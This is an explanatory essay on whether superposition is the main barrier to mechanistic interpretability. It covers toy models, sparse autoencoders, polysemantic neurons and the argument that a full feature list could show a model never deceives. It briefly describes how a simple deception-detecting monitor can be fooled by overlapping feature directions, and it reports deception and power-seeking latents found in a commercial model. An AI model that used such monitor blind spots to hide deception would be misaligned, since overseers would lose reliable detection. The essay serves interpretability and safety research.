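# Is Superposition the Central Obstacle to Interpreting Neural Networks? The Arguments For and Against

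## What does it mean to call superposition the central obstacle?

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, provisionally, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image or the presence of French in a text. A layer's dimensions are the numbers it produces for each input. A layer with 1,000 numbers can represent far more than 1,000 features if the patterns of numbers that represent them overlap, but the overlap makes the numbers hard to interpret. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a trained network does by examining these numbers and the weights that connect them, and many researchers in the field have treated superposition as their main obstacle.

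The idea of superposition came from studying neurons that could not be given a single label. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper called such neurons polysemantic and pointed out a practical problem with them. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider one at a time. The paper also described a car-detecting neuron in the same network whose signal spread, in the next layer, over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. It named this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons, since a later layer can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

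The 2022 paper *Softmax Linear Units* introduced an activation function that made more neurons interpretable, and gave some evidence that the function did so by hiding other features. Later that year, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gave the idea of superposition its present form. It defined superposition as representing more features than there are dimensions, and showed that very small networks do this when trained on certain kinds of synthetic data.

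### Activations, features and directions

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of $m$ numbers, its activation vector $h$, which can be pictured as a point in $m$-dimensional space. In many layers, a simple nonlinear function then acts on each number separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In these layers the individual coordinates have a special status, and researchers call them neurons. Elsewhere, for instance in the running total that the layers of a language model read from and add to, one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing what the network computes, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

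A direction is any fixed mixture of the $m$ coordinates, and a neuron is the special case in which the mixture contains one coordinate only. Suppose the network represents $n$ features. Write $x_i$ for the value of feature $i$ on a given input (zero when the feature is absent) and $W_i$ for its direction. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear when the activation vector is the sum

$$h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots + x_nW_n.$$

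The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks do work this way. It covers some features in its weak form and all of them in its strong form. One early piece of evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear, so a feature can still be a very complicated function of the input. It is harder to say what should count as a feature, and Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions without committing to any.

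To read feature $i$ back from $h$, the obvious move is to measure how far $h$ points along $W_i$. If all directions have length 1, the result is

$$W_i\cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j\neq i} x_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference, the false reading that other active features cause. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but a space with $m$ dimensions can have at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so some must overlap once $n$ exceeds $m$.

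*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the classical lower bound on how much the directions must overlap. For $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of different directions, come to at least $n(n-m)/m$. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap (the root mean square) therefore cannot fall below about 0.03, where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is identical. That overlap is small, and the number of directions that can be this close to perpendicular grows exponentially with $m$. But the interference adds up when many features are active together. With overlaps of 0.03 and random signs, four other features of strength 1 disturb the reading of one feature by about 0.06, and a hundred disturb it by about 0.3. So superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature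 is zero on most inputs. Elhage and colleagues find this plausible for real data, since most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King and most positions in an image do not contain a dog's head.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has $m=1$ and $n=2$. Let the two directions be $W_1 = 1$ and $W_2 = -1$, so that

$$h = x_1 - x_2.$$

Both features are non-negative. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each is either 0 or 1 and is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other. We read back the first feature by applying a ReLU to $h$, and the second by applying a ReLU to $-h$. There are four possible cases.

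| Active features | Share of inputs | $h$ | ReLU reading of $x_1$ | ReLU reading of $x_2$ | Best linear reading of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| only the first | 0.99% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.51 |
| only the second | 0.99% | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.49 |
| both | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The ReLU readings are right in the first three rows. They are wrong in the last row, where the features cancel and the input looks the same as one with no active features, but that happens once in 10,000 inputs. The ReLU leaves about 1% of each feature's variance unexplained, and Shi and colleagues show that this share shrinks to zero as the features become rarer.

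A linear readout, which can only multiply $h$ by a constant and add another, does much worse. The best one for $x_1$ is $h/2 + 0.01$. It can't ignore the negative values that belong to the other feature, so it leaves half of the variance in $x_1$ unexplained, however rare the features are. The code works because the ReLU is nonlinear and can set those negative values to zero.

The network reduces its error by sharing the dimension. If it used the dimension only for $x_1$ and treated $x_2$ as always absent, its expected squared error over the two features would be 0.01. With the shared code and the ReLU, the expected error is 0.0002, fifty times less. In this comparison, sharing gives a lower error whenever each feature is active on fewer than half of all inputs.

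Whether the two features count as recoverable therefore depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues define a set of features as being in superposition if each direction overlaps with another in the set and a single decoder can recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. By this definition, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are in superposition if the decoder can use a ReLU, but not if it must be linear. Researchers often test for a concept named in advance by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on activations. Probes are usually linear, and a linear probe can score poorly even when the concept is present.

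### Why polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition

The cat-and-car neuron does not prove that a network uses superposition. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features, but neurons can also respond to several features when there are no more features than neurons.

Neurons can look polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons each represent one of two features. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees changes the first neuron's value to $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the second's to $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so both neurons respond to both features. But there are still only two features in two dimensions, and their directions are still perpendicular, so they don't interfere and rotating back recovers both.

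*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives an example of polysemanticity that no rotation can remove. A network has one neuron that either fires or does not, and its dataset has four mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for A or B, the network always guesses between two options, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training on this loss therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and found that the neurons still mixed unrelated meanings.

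It is unclear how common these other causes are in large models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists several, but its author had no concrete demonstration of any in a real model and thought that superposition probably accounts for a substantial fraction of polysemantic neurons. The post also cites an attempt to label the language model GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons with short explanations written by GPT-4. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation. This is good evidence that neurons are poor units of explanation, but weaker evidence about why. The reason matters for the choice of tool, because no rotation can give each feature its own coordinate when features outnumber dimensions.

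### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual response is to rewrite $h$ as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to do this. Researchers run the network under study on a large body of text or images, collect the activation vectors, and train the SAE to rebuild them. It first computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(E(h-b)+c),$$

where $E$ is a matrix with one row for each entry of the new list, and $b$ and $c$ are constant offsets. This step is the encoder. The entries of $f$ are the SAE's latents, and there are usually many more of them than the $m$ dimensions of $h$. Each latent $f_j$ has a direction $d_j$ of length 1, and together these directions make up the dictionary. The SAE then rebuilds the activation vector as

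$$\hat h = b + \sum_j f_j d_j.$$

Training adjusts $E$, $b$, $c$ and the directions so as to minimise

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j.$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second penalises activity so that the SAE uses few latents for each input, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The residual is $h - \hat h$.

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 8 billion activation vectors from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 directions, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. They chose SAEs over more powerful algorithms partly because recovering a sparse list exactly from a shorter one is computationally intractable in general, and a strong algorithm might find features that the network itself cannot use. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as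 one layer of the network. They took no position on whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

The one-dimensional example shows how much depends on the sparsity assumption. Apart from slight shrinkage caused by the penalty, an SAE with two latents, with directions $+1$ and $-1$, can reconstruct $h = x_1 - x_2$ perfectly on every input. This includes the one input in 10,000 on which both features are active, where both latents are wrongly zero. The loss does not reflect this error because it compares $h$ with $\hat h$, not the latents with the true values $x_1$ and $x_2$. In a trained network nobody knows those values, so a latent is only a candidate for a feature, and the loss alone cannot confirm that it is one.

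### Four claims in one slogan

Someone who calls superposition the central obstacle to interpreting neural networks is asserting four things together:

1. Trained networks represent more features than their layers have dimensions.
2. Understanding a network requires a list of its features.
3. Making the list requires undoing superposition.
4. Undoing superposition comes before the field's other problems.

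The claim that trained networks are in superposition is empirical. Elhage and colleagues hypothesized that the networks used in practice are noisy simulations of larger, sparser ones, but they thought it very unclear how much of their toy results would carry over to real networks.

The need for a list is a different kind of claim. It is about what understanding consists of, so no measurement of overlapping directions could settle it. The volume of activation space grows exponentially with $m$, so nobody can survey it point by point, and researchers need to break it into parts that they can understand separately. Elhage and colleagues also had a safety motive. A complete list of features would let someone make statements about everything a model might do. This approach is now known as enumerative safety, and they called it the most promising path they could see.

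"Undoing superposition" has a loose sense and a literal one. In the loose sense, it means finding what Elhage and colleagues call a "solution to superposition", which is any method that lets one list all the features, or equivalently unfold the activations into a space with one coordinate per feature. It is then true by definition that listing the features requires a solution to superposition. The claim is informative only if it means that overlap between feature directions is why simpler ways of listing the features fail. In the literal sense, undoing superposition means building a network without any. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron is active at a time, and found that this is not enough to make the neurons readable.

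The claim that superposition takes priority appears most plainly in *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note on the aims of Anthropic's interpretability research. Olah describes a range of attractive projects as "blocked by the need to resolve foundational issues like superposition", and he expects that even handing interpretability over to AI systems would require solving it. But he also treats scalability as an obstacle. He sketches a route to broad safety claims that would open if researchers "can solve both superposition and scalability", though he calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

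A problem can also come first without being the hardest. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *What are polysemantic neurons*, Olah said after the dictionary learning results of 2023 that superposition had become "primarily an engineering problem". He could still think it had to be solved first. If sparse autoencoders disappoint, that counts against his optimism about the engineering but leaves open whether superposition should have come first.

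## Why would listing a network's features require undoing superposition?

Elhage and colleagues put superposition first because of what they wanted to be able to say about AI systems. They hoped that a complete list of features would give them confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. One can set out their argument as four premises and a conclusion:

1. To show that a network never does something, one must make a statement that covers every unit of its computation.
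2. Those units are features.
3. Neurons are not features, because there are more features than neurons.
4. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space.
5. So one must find the feature directions.

The conclusion does not yet involve superposition. If the feature directions were perpendicular, a simple search would find them. The argument therefore also needs the claim that this search fails when the directions overlap.

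### From "never" to a list of parts

Testing a model on examples cannot show that it never does something. If a behaviour occurs on one input in a billion, ten million randomly chosen test inputs will miss it 99% of the time. The inputs that matter may also look nothing like the test set. Olah noted in 2023 that machine learning normally deals with averages over a fixed distribution, while safety concerns the worst case outside that distribution.

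Programmers can't test a program on every input, but they can read its code. If no line deletes files, the program won't delete files on any input. A complete list of a network's features would serve the same purpose as the code, because we could check every part of the network instead of every input. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk given after the 2022 paper, Olah described the goal roughly as showing that the model will never deliberately do X in any situation it could be in. His best guess was to do this by showing that no feature takes part in the model's deliberately doing X.

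The simplest version of this would be "the model has no deception feature", but that would probably be false. Elhage and colleagues expected any model that has to represent the world to represent unsavoury behaviour too. They suggested a subtler claim, that none of the model's deception features participate in circuits X, Y and Z, where a circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. As they expected, such features do exist. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, and found latents related to deception, power-seeking and flattery of the user. They warned against reading much into this, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

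The subtler claim requires much more than a list of features. Someone has to recognise every deception feature, decide in advance which circuits would turn it into deceptive behaviour, and read the weights well enough to rule out any connection between them. Elhage and colleagues left X, Y and Z as placeholders, and Olah said in 2023 that it was very unclear how anyone would capture the word "deliberate". The list also has to be complete, because a missing deception feature could be the one that takes part in circuit X.

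Each premise can fail in its own way, and later sections test all of them.

| Premise | How it could fail | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Never" requires a statement about every unit | Partial knowledge may be enough for the safety claims people need | How much can be learned without undoing superposition? |
| 2. The units are features | Nobody can say precisely what counts as one feature, or features may consist of smaller parts | Is "feature" defined well enough to be counted? and Are features independent atoms, or combinations of parts? |
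| 3. There are more features than neurons | Neurons may mix meanings for other reasons | Are trained networks in superposition, or only toy models? |
| 4. Each feature corresponds to a direction | Some features may be curved or take up several dimensions | What if features are curved or have several dimensions? |

Even if the argument's premises are true, a full list of directions could still leave much of the network's behaviour unexplained. The section on what would remain if superposition were undone covers this possibility.

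### Why known directions cannot be peeled off one at a time

If a layer's feature directions were all perpendicular, one could find them one at a time, even if they did not line up with the neurons. This could be done with a procedure like Gram–Schmidt, a textbook method for building a set of perpendicular directions. After finding one interpretable direction, one would remove the part of every activation vector that lies along it and search what is left. The removal would not affect the remaining features, since their directions are perpendicular to the removed one, and each step would leave a smaller space to search.

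Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this fails under superposition, even when we know for certain that a given direction is a feature direction. Three features in a plane, with directions of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart, are enough to show why.

| Feature | Direction | What remains after deleting $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $W_1 = (1,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 0)$ |
| 2 | $W_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87)$ | $(0,\ 0.87)$ |
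| 3 | $W_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$ | $(0,\ -0.87)$ |

Deleting $W_1$ sets the first coordinate of every activation vector to zero, leaving only the number $0.87\,(x_2 - x_3)$. The other two features now point in opposite directions along one line, so they cancel whenever they are equally active. The search can then find only the vertical axis, which is 30 degrees away from both $W_2$ and the reverse of $W_3$. Deleting that axis too leaves nothing, so the search returns two directions for three features, and the second direction is wrong.

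A more careful method would subtract only the first feature's own contribution, $x_1W_1$, and leave everything else in place. But this requires the value of $x_1$, and the reading along $W_1$ is

$$W_1\cdot h = x_1 - \tfrac12(x_2 + x_3).$$

Correcting the reading requires knowing $x_2$ and $x_3$, and therefore the directions that the search hasn't found yet. The reading is correct on inputs where only the first feature is active, which is one reason sparsity matters so much to the methods that work. Sparse autoencoders fit all the directions together instead of one after another.

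### What a full list would allow

Someone who already has the full list $W_1, W_2, W_3$ still can't determine the feature values behind an activation vector $h$ from $h$ alone, because there are two equations and three unknowns. Since $W_1 + W_2 + W_3 = 0$, adding the same amount to all three values leaves $h$ unchanged. For example, $h = (1, 0)$ fits the values $(1, 0, 0)$, $(1.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ and infinitely many others.

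If features are sparse, meaning usually zero, and never negative, the sensible choice among them is the one with the most zeros, here $(1, 0, 0)$. In this example, the rule recovers the true values unless all three features are on. For instance, it returns $(2, 1, 0)$ when the true values are $(3, 2, 1)$. If each feature is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the others, all three are on for an average of one input in a million. Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a long list that is mostly zeros from a much shorter list of measurements.

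Elhage and colleagues claimed that listing a network's features is equivalent to undoing its superposition. Anyone who can list the feature directions can, with high probability, "unfold" the activations into those of a larger network with one neuron per feature. Conversely, in a network where each feature has its own neuron, one can list the features by listing the neurons. They therefore use "solution to superposition" for any method that does either.

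Both halves of the equivalence have conditions. Unfolding relies on sparsity, and since exact sparse recovery is intractable in general, having a list of directions does not guarantee that unfolding takes little compute. In the other direction, a network without superposition need not have one feature per neuron, as Bricken and colleagues showed with models in which only one neuron is active at a time. The equivalence also assumes that every feature has a direction. A feature without one would be missing from both the list and the unfolded activations, and its absence could not be detected from either.

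Elhage and colleagues thought that several other goals of interpretability also depend on solving superposition. With pure features, one can describe a vision model's response to a dog's head as a floppy ear, short golden fur and a snout. One can also make sense of weights. In his talk, Olah showed a car detector in InceptionV1 that responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The weights into it are readable because the neurons they connect are readable too.

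Their most practical example was a simple safety check. Suppose researchers flag possible deception by measuring the cosine of the angle between a new activation vector and the deception direction, which is 1 when the two line up and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the deception feature is active along with four unrelated features, all of strength 1 and perpendicular to one another, the score is $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$. If the deception feature is inactive but five unrelated features of strength 1 are active, perpendicular to one another and each overlapping the deception direction by 0.2, the score is $5 \times 0.2/\sqrt5$, also about 0.45, so the check cannot distinguish the two inputs. In unfolded activations, the deception coordinate would be 1 on the first input and 0 on the second.

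An overlap of 0.2 is large, and smaller overlaps would do less damage. The example shows that such a check can mislead, but how often this happens in a real model has to be measured.

In the toy models, features that often occurred together tended to have perpendicular directions, so on a narrow range of inputs the active features formed an ordinary basis without overlap. This suggested that one could avoid the problem by studying a model on one kind of text at a time. Elhage and colleagues did not think this was enough, because safety claims need accounts that hold for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. In his talk, Olah likewise worried about a feature that activates very rarely, along a direction nobody has examined, and makes the model behave quite differently.

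This objection to local bases is only as strong as the first premise. Someone who wants to know how a model handles French legal texts may need just a basis that works on those texts. A local basis is inadequate only for claims that the model never does something on any input.

### Three routes

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to solve superposition. They believed all three would work on the toy models but thought they looked very difficult for large language models.

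One way to avoid superposition is to train networks that don't have it. This was easy in the toy models. Adding a penalty on the total activity of the hidden layer removed superposition but raised the loss, in effect by dropping features whose importance fell below a threshold. The researchers also tried training against adversarial inputs, since overlap between directions lets an attacker disturb one feature by changing others. This reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% as large as the input, which they found unsatisfying. They were more encouraged that superposition in the toy models appeared and disappeared abruptly as conditions changed, which suggested that every model may have a regime with no superposition.

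Removing superposition while keeping the number of neurons fixed could make a language model perform much worse. The rarer a network's features are, the more of them can share a neuron, and language is full of rare features. For example, Elhage and colleagues noted that language models can produce facts about several of them, though their names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). Olah guessed that his own name makes up one in a hundred million, or one in a billion. Vertical edges, by contrast, turn up many times in a single photograph. So a language model with superposition may perform as well as a much larger one without it.

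Elhage and colleagues were less sure that the number of neurons is the right thing to hold fixed, because the real limit on a model is the amount of arithmetic it takes to run. Suppose one neuron serves three features, each active on 0.1% of tokens. A standard network computes every neuron on every token, so giving each feature its own neuron would triple the arithmetic. If a network computed only its active neurons, three separate neurons that each fire on 0.1% of tokens would take no more arithmetic than a shared neuron that fires on 0.3%, and the features would not interfere. Mixture-of-experts models partly do this by dividing their neurons into blocks and running only a few blocks on each input. Elhage and colleagues used these models to argue that a competitive network without superposition remained plausible, though they did not say that these models were the right path. Even an uncompetitive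 network without superposition would help researchers, who could use its known features to study superposition in normal models.

Another way is to leave the network as it is and search afterwards for an overcomplete basis, a set of directions larger than the number of dimensions. Collect the activation vectors for $d$ inputs as the rows of a matrix $H$ with $m$ columns, and look for two matrices such that

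$$H \approx AB,$$

where $A$ has $n$ columns and is mostly zeros, and $B$ has $n$ rows. The rows of $B$ are the feature directions, and the rows of $A$ are the unfolded activations. Sparse autoencoders are one way to approximate this factorisation, and most of the field went on to take this route.

Searching for features after training cannot harm the network's performance, but Elhage and colleagues listed several drawbacks. Nobody knows in advance how many features to look for. The directions the search finds are "virtual neurons", one step removed from the network's actual parts. When a network is trained to avoid superposition, interference raises the loss and so helps to remove superposition, whereas a search after training has to deal with whatever overlap remains. The search could also be very large. They imagined millions of neurons, billions of tokens and a dictionary of directions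 perhaps a thousand times larger than the layer. For a layer of one million neurons, this comes to a billion directions with a million numbers each, or $10^{15}$ numbers.

The remaining way is a hybrid, in which one trains a network to have less superposition, or changes its architecture, so that the later search becomes easier. Elhage and colleagues had a neat reason to think that a small reduction would be nearly free. Let $L(s)$ be the loss of a network with an amount $s$ of superposition. If training settles on the amount $s^*$ that minimises the loss, the slope of $L$ there is zero, and reducing $s$ by a small $\delta$ changes the loss by only about

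$$\tfrac12\,L''(s^*)\,\delta^2.$$

The penalty for a 1% reduction is then about a hundredth of the penalty for a 10% reduction. The argument doesn't establish how much reduction the later search would need, and a large reduction could still carry a large penalty.

### Who holds the view, and how strongly

The strongest statement comes from Olah's talk, where he called superposition the question on which mechanistic interpretability's impact on safety would "rise or fall". He was more optimistic about scalability, but thought it hard to work on while researchers lacked access to the units they wanted to understand. He said the field could do other valuable work without solving superposition, but would give up a great deal.

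The Alignment Forum essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* identified the strategy of checking every feature for safety in both the 2022 paper and Olah's 2023 note. It argued that the strategy implies a strong version of the second and fourth premises that is probably untrue, though its author was unsure whether any individual researcher strongly held that version. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, called dictionary learning the natural approach "if one believes" the linear representation and superposition hypotheses.

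In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a co-author of the original paper, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the difficulty of interpreting superposition had "blocked progress for a while", until sparse autoencoders offered a way to find more understandable concepts. He still called superposition a central problem for language models, much worse there than in vision. He wrote that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, while even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at about 3%. The true share may be lower, since about 65% of the 34 million latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary never activated on a sample of ten million tokens.

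A list that covers 3% of a model's features cannot support a claim about all of them. But Amodei had also changed his goal. He compared it to a medical scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, and he said Anthropic's target for 2027 was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems". Neither goal requires a complete list. A list with large gaps can still reveal a problem, although it cannot show that there are no others. Amodei also asked "So what?" about knowing every concept and circuit, because researchers would still have to turn that knowledge into ways of reducing risk.

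Other researchers at Anthropic still treat superposition as central, but they have shifted their attention from activations to weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss connections that superposition creates between features, which can obscure the useful connections. They call these "a central issue" for anyone who wants to describe how a model's circuits work in general, rather than explain its behaviour on one example. They had turned to single examples mainly to avoid this problem. Anyone making the safety claim about circuits X, Y and Z cannot avoid it that way, because the claim is general. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) also attributes to superposition two main difficulties in reading a network's weights like a program.

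Anthropic repeats the view in an information sheet for general readers, which says that truly understanding AI models takes specialised methods for breaking down superposition. Views outside the company tend to be milder. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) lists superposition as one key challenge alongside others, such as the difficulty of interpreting emergent behaviour in large models.

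A theoretical result by Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, bears on how hard the obstacle is in principle. Liu notes that others have described superposition as a potentially fundamental barrier, because a layer with more features than dimensions seems to leave the features unidentifiable. He then considers a function of the form

$$f(x) = \sigma_1(v_1\cdot x) + \dots + \sigma_n(v_n\cdot x),$$

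where each $v_i$ is a feature direction and each $\sigma_i$ is the response to that feature. He proves that an algorithm can recover the directions, up to sign, by querying $f$ at points of its choice, even when $n$ exceeds the number of dimensions. The directions must not be nearly identical, and the responses must be nonlinear.

The three directions at 120 degrees show why nonlinearity matters. If each response is simply $W_i\cdot x$, the responses always sum to zero, so querying the sum can't reveal that the features exist. With responses of $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot x)$, the sum has a crease along the line perpendicular to each direction, so the directions can be found by locating the creases.

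Overlap between directions therefore does not by itself make features impossible to find. Liu's result does not yet provide a method for language models, however. It assumes that the function is close to a sum of separate responses in a known representation space, and a network with many layers may not have that form. It also assumes the fourth premise, since each feature in the sum has a single direction.

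## Are trained networks in superposition, or only toy models?

Nobody can count the features in an ordinary trained network, because nobody knows in advance what they are. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on synthetic data whose features they had chosen. Their experiments show that training can produce superposition. The evidence on whether it does so in language models and image classifiers is more indirect.

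### How the toy networks store features

Each input to the toy network is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, and each number is a feature by construction. A feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the $n$ numbers into $m$ and then tries to rebuild them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the feature direction $W_i$, and the network uses the same directions for writing and for reading. The vector $b$ holds one constant per feature. Training minimises

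$$L = \sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ matters. Elhage and colleagues also trained the same network without the ReLU, for comparison.

With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the result depends on how sparse the features are.

| Sparsity | Inputs with two or more active features | What the network stores |
|---|---|---|
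| 0% | 100% | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | 26% | The four most important features, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% | 8% | All five features, as a pentagon |

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, and the rest are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If a single feature is active with value 1, the ReLU removes the negative outputs for the two distant features, but the output for each neighbour is still 0.31. A negative $b$ can remove these false outputs too, but it makes the outputs for weaker features too small. If the directions have a length of about 1.2 and each entry of $b$ is about −0.45, the neighbours' outputs are zero and the active feature's output is still 1, but a feature with value 0.5 has an output of only 0.28. The trained networks had a slightly negative $b$, a compromise between these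 two errors.

The loss shows why the ReLU makes such a difference. When features are very sparse, most of the inputs that matter have one active feature. If its value is 1, the loss over these inputs is proportional to

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2.$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second is the loss from interference. An overlap adds nothing to the loss when $W_j\cdot W_i + b_j$ is below zero, because the ReLU outputs zero. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss, whatever its sign, and Elhage and colleagues showed that such a network never lowers its loss by representing more features than it has dimensions.

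*Toy Models of Superposition* reports the same pattern with 20 features in five dimensions, where each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. The linear network always kept the five most important features, as did the ReLU network when the features were dense. As sparsity rose, the less important features began to share dimensions in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and at high sparsity even the most important ones did. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

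To describe the sharing, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature, the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j(W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The sum runs over all features, including feature $i$ itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, one in an opposite pair scores 1/2, and one at a corner of the pentagon scores 2/5. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at these and a few other fractions because the directions formed regular shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry looked almost too elegant to be true, and expected that some of it was specific to their set-up.

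Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity a feature's capacity, and the capacities in a layer can add up to at most $m$. Superposition therefore lets a network give features fractions of a dimension but does not increase the total. This helps only if a fraction of a dimension is nearly as useful as a whole one. In the models the paper analyses, many features get either a full dimension or none.

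### How a toy network computes with shared neurons

A layer also has to compute new features from old ones. To test whether this can happen in superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each input, with input values now between −1 and 1:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x), \qquad y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2h+b).$$

Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, a network whose features don't share neurons needs two neurons per feature to compute the absolute value. A network trained with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution.

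With 100 features and 40 neurons, a network that didn't share neurons between features could handle at most 20 features. The network behaved roughly this way when each feature was active on at least 30% of inputs, with every neuron serving one feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly mixed. At 3%, a small number of neurons served many of the less important features, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly polysemantic. Comparing losses across these runs doesn't measure the benefit of sharing, because changing the sparsity changes the task.

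Elhage and colleagues also worked out how one of these networks shares a neuron between two features. Suppose the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - \tfrac12x_2)$, and the network adds half the result to the output for feature 1 and twice the result to the output for feature 2.

- If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2=0$, the neuron's value is 2. It adds 1 to the output for feature 1, which is correct, and 4 to the output for feature 2, which is badly wrong.
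- If $x_1=0$ and $x_2=-1$, the neuron's value is ½. It adds 1 to the output for feature 2, which is correct, and only ¼ to the output for feature 1.

Nearly all the interference runs from feature 1 to feature 2, so one more neuron can suppress it. That neuron fires when $x_1$ is positive and pushes the output for feature 2 below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. The network then misses feature 2 when both features are active, which is rare if they are sparse.

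### What else could explain polysemantic neurons?

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition, and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, to carry over to real networks, but they were much less sure that the geometry would. Their best test was whether real networks look as the toy models predict, and they thought the networks did. Real layers often contain both clean and polysemantic neurons. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, which fits the theory if high-level features such as floppy ears are rarer than edges.

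This test is weak because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as in the earlier example of the rotated pair of features. Rotation alone is less likely to explain polysemantic neurons in layers where a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. When Elhage and colleagues added such a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy network, the features tended to line up with neurons.

Redundancy could also make neurons polysemantic. In a layer with four neurons and two features, for example, neurons 1 and 3 could compute $x_1 + x_2$ while neurons 2 and 4 compute $x_1 - x_2$. All four neurons are then polysemantic, even though the layer has more neurons than features. Both features can still be recovered after any one neuron is deleted. Dropout, which deletes random neurons at each training step, should therefore favor networks that spread features over several neurons in this way.

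Lecomte and colleagues (2024) described a further cause, which they call incidental polysemanticity. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), they proved that random initialisation can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are more neurons than features. At the start of training, each feature happens to fit some neuron slightly better than the others, and regularisation or noise can then concentrate the feature in that neuron. Two features collide if they start out fitting the same neuron best. With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs will collide if each feature's best-fitting neuron is random and independent of the others. Lecomte and colleagues showed that a constant fraction of these collisions lasts.

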